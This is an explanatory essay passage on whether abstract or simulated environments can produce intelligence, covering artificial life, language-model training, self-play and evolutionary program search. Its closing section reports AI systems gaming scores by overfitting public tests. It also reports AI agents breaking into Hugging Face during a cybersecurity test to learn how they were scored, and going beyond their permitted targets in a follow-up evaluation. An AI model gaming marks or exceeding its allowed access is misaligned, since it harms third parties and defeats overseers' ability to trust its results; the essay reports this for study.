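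*TerraLingua* (2026) takes the second view. It says that classical artificial-life systems often stall because their worlds have too little meaningful structure for creatures to build on. It includes physics-based worlds in this criticism, so it is not objecting to crude physics. Its own world is populated by language models with no set objectives, and another AI system interprets their behaviour afterwards. This may well produce a richer society, and it can show what intelligent agents do in a world. But the agents were intelligent from the start, so the experiment can't show whether the world would have made them intelligent.

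Avida better supports the idea that the environment can be the obstacle. Its populations failed to evolve EQU when only EQU earned a reward, but often succeeded when simpler operations did too, even though the search procedure and the limit on running time were the same. Even the successful populations would eventually have run out of problems, because the researchers rewarded only nine operations. A creature that could perform all nine could improve further only by copying itself more efficiently.

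Intelligence may also fail to evolve because of the search method. Bejjani and colleagues' creatures could not have evolved a memory in any world, however realistic its terrain, because the program could generate only networks without one. Lin made the same point about the range of possible brains. A search can also lose variety too early. Gupta and colleagues deleted the oldest bodies instead of the worst, which gave lines that started badly time to improve. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia* ranks creatures by several measures, so that different kinds can survive. Evolutionary search probably has some chance of working on a larger scale, since *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) cites networks with millions of parameters that were trained by evolution and performed competitively on standard tests. But those networks were trained to improve a definite score, which an open-ended world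 may not provide.

These explanations are compatible, and fixing one problem may achieve nothing while another remains. For example, creatures without memory can't take advantage of a rich world, and a better brain is no use on a beach where the only thing to do is walk to the food and back. Computation is certainly in short supply, and the plateaus suggest that many worlds and brain designs also run out of room for improvement. There is much less reason to blame crude physics. A direct test would start with copies of one stalled population and give each copy a different improvement, such as more computation, new rivals and resources, a brain with memory, or finer physics. The experiments described here changed things such as the size of the world, the creatures' senses and the tasks they faced, but none started from a stalled population or tried finer physics, so they don't show whether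 finer physics would restart progress.

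## Whether abstract tasks are enough to produce general reasoning

No digital creature has evolved the intelligence of a crow, but AI systems trained in other ways now solve research problems in mathematics. They learn mainly from text and from tasks that a program can mark, with little or no simulated physics. Supporters of purpose-built environments can cite these systems as evidence that abstract tasks are enough. A sceptic can reply that the text came from people, whose own intelligence evolved in the real world.

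### What language models can do

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the language model of that name in September 2026, reports that the model scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The model also helped to improve a well-known result, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 240 apart, by reducing the 240 to 186. The proof was new, so the model can't have copied it from its training text.

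In ARC-AGI-3, a model is more like a simulated creature, because it has to discover how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's own software connected it to the test, and 62.7 per cent with the standard software (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Even the lower score is about twice the 30.2 per cent that OpenAI lists for a competing model, Claude Opus 5.

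A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, the program checks the answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. *Reasoning Core* (2026) presents software that generates such tasks and scores the responses, using separate solver programs to make sure the official answers are right.

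These environments need very little computation compared with the model. A language model performs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number in its network) for each token it writes, so a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^13 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If the checker runs a short program for a tenth of a second on a processor core that performs 10^10 operations per second, it uses 10^9 operations, less than 0.01% of what the model uses. In the earlier formula, e/k is therefore negligible compared with a.

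Even on longer tasks, running the model takes far more computation than running the environment. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A virtual computer running at 5 × 10^10 operations per second would perform 1.2 × 10^14 operations in that time. A model that used 100 billion parameters for each token and wrote 100,000 tokens would perform 2 × 10^16 operations, more than 150 times as many.

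Tasks like these are abstract in that they involve no physics, but they are also completely realistic. The Python interpreter that checks a model's code during training is the same program that will run its code afterwards, so there is no reality gap between training and use. A sceptic could fairly say that this realism has helped language models become good programmers, but the world they train in is software, which a computer can reproduce exactly with very little computation.

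### Whether the models inherited the world's influence

Language models differ from evolved creatures both in how they learn and in what they learn from. Gradient training calculates whether a small increase in each of the network's connection strengths would improve the result, then adjusts them all at once. An evolutionary search uses only each candidate's score. It may therefore need vastly more trials, but that is no reason to think it needs a different kind of world. Grimmer's model supports this, because the average genome of a small population in the model roughly follows the gradient of log fitness.

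The training text is a more serious difference, because people wrote it about things they had dropped, planted, repaired and fought over in the real world. A model trained on thousands of accounts of dropped cups can learn that cups break, even though no simulation calculated the fall. The model's success may therefore depend on the real world's influence through the text, in which case it doesn't show that intelligence can develop without that influence.

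Grimmer estimates how much language our ancestors heard while evolution shaped the human ability to learn it. An unbroken line of parents and children, hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, would hear 730 billion words. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and current models are often trained on trillions. He calls the similarity a remarkable coincidence. It may not mean much, because our ancestors also saw what the speakers were doing and passed on almost none of what they heard through their genes, while a language model is trained on the words alone and retains what it learns from all of them.

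In a 1988 passage that Grimmer quotes, Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He believed that it works only because much older knowledge of perception and movement supports it. Language models are strong evidence that not every reasoner needs that knowledge first-hand, because they have no bodies and learn mostly from text, yet they don't reason badly. They don't rule out that someone with a body, such as the people who wrote the text, had to acquire the knowledge first.

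This objection removes some of the evidence for purpose-built environments without adding any for realistic ones. To find out whether abstract environments can produce reasoning by themselves, researchers have to leave out the human data.

### Self-play

Games provide the clearest examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go, chess and shogi better than any person, starting from the rules and playing only against itself. A world whose rules fit on a page can therefore produce extraordinary skill without any data from human play. But AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game, and each network could only play its own game.

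A player can learn a great deal from a world with few rules, and *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) discusses why. With unlimited computation, a player could work out perfect play from the rules by brute force and would have nothing to learn. A player with limited computation benefits from storing the patterns it has already found, so its network ends up holding far more than the program that defines the game. However, what the player learns in such a simple world may be useful only there.

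*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play from games to reasoning about computer programs. One language model both sets the problems and solves them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden, and a Python interpreter checks the answer. The model's reward for setting a problem is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or zero if it never solves it. The reward is therefore 0.9 for a problem it solves once in ten attempts and 0.1 for one it solves nine times. This formula favours problems that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The variance-maximising generator described earlier would favour problems that the model solves half the time.

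Two models with 7 billion parameters improved by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests after practising only on code. This is substantial transfer from one abstract environment to another. People supplied none of the practice problems, but both models had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Larger models gained more, with code-specialised versions of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The larger models may have acquired more abilities from text for self-play to bring out, or they may learn more from any set of problems. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every model had learned from text first.

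### Automata and random programs

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained language models on patterns produced by cellular automata rather than by people. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change state together, each according to its own state and its neighbours'. The study used the simplest kind, a row of cells that are each on or off and respond only to themselves and the cells on either side, which allows 256 possible rules. The researchers trained a separate small model to predict the patterns from each rule they selected, then froze the main part of the network and trained only its input and output layers on new tasks. These included continuing a sequence in which shapes moved, turned and changed colour, and predicting the moves in strong players' chess games.

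Models that had trained on complicated patterns generally learned the shape puzzles sooner and predicted chess moves better. Uniform and repetitive patterns were less useful, and so were some chaotic ones, which fits the earlier point that a world of random noise gives a creature nothing to learn. Most of the models eventually mastered the puzzles whichever patterns they had trained on, so the benefit was mainly in speed. These results are much too modest to support Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that exposure to complexity may be all intelligence needs to emerge.

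In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) briefly trained larger models on automata before the usual training on text. Each automaton was a 12-by-12 grid whose rule was a tiny neural network with random connection strengths. Every sequence had a new rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier part of the sequence to predict the rest. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, this preparation used 164 million tokens, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the 32 billion tokens of text that followed in one experiment. It improved the models' perplexity, a standard measure of how well they predict text, by 4 to 6 per cent, and it helped more than preparing them with ten times as many tokens of ordinary text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports significant improvements when only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training data came from simple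 algorithms.

Random numbers can become useful training data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) explains that they contain no patterns at first, but that passing them through a randomly chosen computation adds some. Under the right conditions, passing the result through further random computations adds more.

The main experiment by Cowsik and colleagues is the most direct attempt to do without inherited data. It starts with two untrained networks, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, a computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict their output one byte at a time. The researchers considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can always produce such output by adding random bytes. They instead rewarded output that would change the learner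 in the same direction as its recent learning, since lasting changes are more likely to come from learnable patterns.

The researchers then tested the learner on web text, images, speech, music and DNA, although it had never trained on any of them. Its errors fell as the amount of computation C increased, roughly according to

error = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the error that remains however much computation the learner uses, and A is a constant. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of the error above E. Learners trained on randomly chosen programs in the same language improved much more slowly. The generator was also better than chance at finding mathematical patterns. It produced a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random sampling would probably have taken more than 53,000 rounds.

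The table shows how much each kind of training helped with tasks that involve some reasoning.

| Study | Environment | Human data | Effect on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One simple automaton | Chess games, for the input and output layers | Faster learning of shape puzzles; better prediction of chess moves |
| Lee and colleagues | Thousands of automata, then text | Over 99% of the training | School mathematics, 36.6% to 37.9% with 32 attempts; BigBench-Lite, a varied set of tasks, 25.9% to 36.5% with 4 attempts; no significant gain in programming |
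| Cowsik and colleagues | Programs written by another network | None in training; some to choose settings | Nearly 100% at reversing strings and two similar tasks after several examples; partial success at finding sums, maximums and minimums |
| Zhao and colleagues | Self-made programming problems | All of the starting model's training | Mathematics up by 10.9 and 15.2 points |

The largest gains on difficult problems came from the models trained on the most human data. The best result so far without human data is a network that can infer a simple rule from a few examples and apply it. The network developed this component of reasoning without a body, a landscape or any English text, but it is still very far from being able to prove theorems.

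The experiment was also tiny. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest learner, with 24 million parameters and 34 billion tokens, used about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Its limited ability is therefore weak evidence of what the method could achieve at a larger scale, although nobody knows how long the steady improvement would continue.

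Cowsik and colleagues suggest a distinction that helps make the inherited-data objection more precise. Some of what a model learns from text is universal, such as how to copy a pattern or follow one structure nested inside another. The rest is contingent, or specific to one particular world, such as the capital of France, which a model could not learn from random programs. If general reasoning is mostly universal, a world without realistic physics could in principle produce it, and the creature could learn the facts later. Proving theorems seems to be mostly universal, while judging whether a neighbour is lying depends much more on knowing what neighbours are like.

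They also compared their method with training on artificial grammars, an environment built to reward skill with nested structure. Training on the grammars helped with that purpose but weakened other abilities. The resulting models predicted text and computer code better than models trained with the original method, but predicted images, music and speech worse. They did well on only one of six tasks that required learning from examples.

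### Evolving programs

None of these experiments used an evolutionary search in the usual sense, although the generator refined random variants of its best programs. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, reviewed the results of evolutionary searches and found that none had produced non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. One system he discusses took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and more than six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans".

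Yampolskiy rejected the idea that the environments had been too simple, because the Internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are highly complex. This argument is weak because a complex environment can help only a search that takes place in it, and most of the searches he reviewed scored programs on small, fixed problems. He blamed a lack of computation and the fact that small changes usually break a working program, which leaves evolution no smooth path to follow. Ray and Lenski's colleagues had shown that designers can reduce the second problem by choosing a more forgiving programming language and rewarding intermediate steps, neither of which involves more realistic physics.

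He also pointed out that automatic marking has a limit, because it is hard to see how a program could score an operating system without having people use it, and waiting for people would make each generation extremely slow. The purpose-built approach works best for abilities that a program can score, which may not include all of general intelligence.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, reduces the problem of broken programs by having language models propose the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the process: a model alters some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among its uses. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source successor that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported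 results on five of nine problems.

Some of these programs would surely take a person more than an hour to write, but a programmer first gives the system expert instructions, some initial code and the evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. Choosing what to reward can also be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert users spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards before AlphaEvolve reached valid solutions.

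The search itself may contribute less than the word "evolution" suggests. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four similar systems, each lasting 100 rounds. The best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting program, and about 30 per cent of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. When so few steps produce a good program, the language model that proposed them must account for much of the result. These systems show that a scored task can guide an evolutionary search to useful results when the model proposing the changes can already program, but not that the task could have produced that ability.

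Evolution strategies are a closer test of whether abstract tasks need gradients. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, the method makes many copies of a network, adds small random changes to the connection strengths of each, and scores them all. It then updates the original:

new strengths = old strengths + α × the average of (score × random change)

α sets the size of the step, and the scores are relative to the average. Suppose one copy has a connection that is 0.1 stronger and scores 1 above average, while another has the same connection 0.1 weaker and scores 1 below. Both results lead the method to strengthen the connection. The method never calculates a gradient directly, so it needs only the scores, like other evolutionary searches.

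In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues were the first to adjust all the parameters of a language model with billions of them in this way. The method was competitive with reinforcement learning in several areas, including mathematical reasoning. So abstract tasks can improve reasoning even when the search receives only scores. But the models had already learned as much from text, through gradient training, as any other language model.

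Training a model from the start by this method is harder. With N copies and D connection strengths, the correlation between the average change and the best direction is roughly √(N/D) when N is much smaller than D. A thousand copies of a network with a billion connections would give a correlation of about 0.001, and a million copies would give 0.03. This helps explain why *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that initial training needed large populations. Methods that try a single random direction at a time can still fine-tune a finished model, presumably because many different small changes improve a model that is already well trained. The difficulty is the number of trials, N in the formula for total computation, and more detailed surroundings would make each trial take more computation.

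### Long tasks and physical skills

GPT-6 Astra excels at mathematics but is noticeably weaker at long pieces of ordinary work, which suggests that abstract tasks aren't enough for every kind of intelligence. OpenAI reports that it scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests workflow automation, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for mathematics, since test designers choose how hard a test is. They are also rising quickly. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1 and 37.3 per cent.

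These weaknesses don't suggest a need for realistic physics, because the tasks take place entirely on computers. They fit better with the earlier argument about delayed consequences. In 40 minutes, a model can get a hundred pieces of feedback from questions that take 24 seconds each, but only one from a single long task marked at the end. Training on long tasks therefore needs more computation for the same amount of feedback, even if simulating the environment takes none. Designers can give marks for intermediate steps, but then they have to know which steps lead to success.

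Physical skills are a better test of the sceptic's view. The results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra all come from tests on a computer, so they provide no direct evidence about whether such a model could learn to repair a pipe or carry a tray of glasses. Truong and colleagues thought that accurate physics remained essential for learning to walk or handle objects, and the success of language models doesn't contradict this. But if a machine reasoned well and dropped the glasses, that would show only that text and puzzles don't teach dexterity, not that reasoning requires a physical world.

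### Gaming the marks

An environment made of scored tasks rewards whatever raises the score, which may not be the ability its designers wanted. Pelleriti and colleagues checked this on programming contest problems, where the search had access to a public score but the contest judges used separate, private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they attempted, meaning that they adapted to the public tests at the expense of the private ones. On one problem, one system's private rating rose by 1,606 points while another's fell by 1,610, even though the second system's public score had improved.

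Language models can also go outside the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later built an evaluation based on the incident. It gives models a difficult or impossible task and records whether they go beyond the target they have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests developers can reduce such behaviour, at least in situations like the one they test.

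Overfitting and breaking into computers have different implications for whether abstract tasks are enough. A program that adapts to the public tests has failed to learn the general skill, just like the creature that always turned left in the maze. The agents that broke into another organisation's computers to find out how a test worked showed considerable general ability, but used it for something the designers didn't want. More accurate physics would not have prevented the break-in, because the computers they attacked were real.
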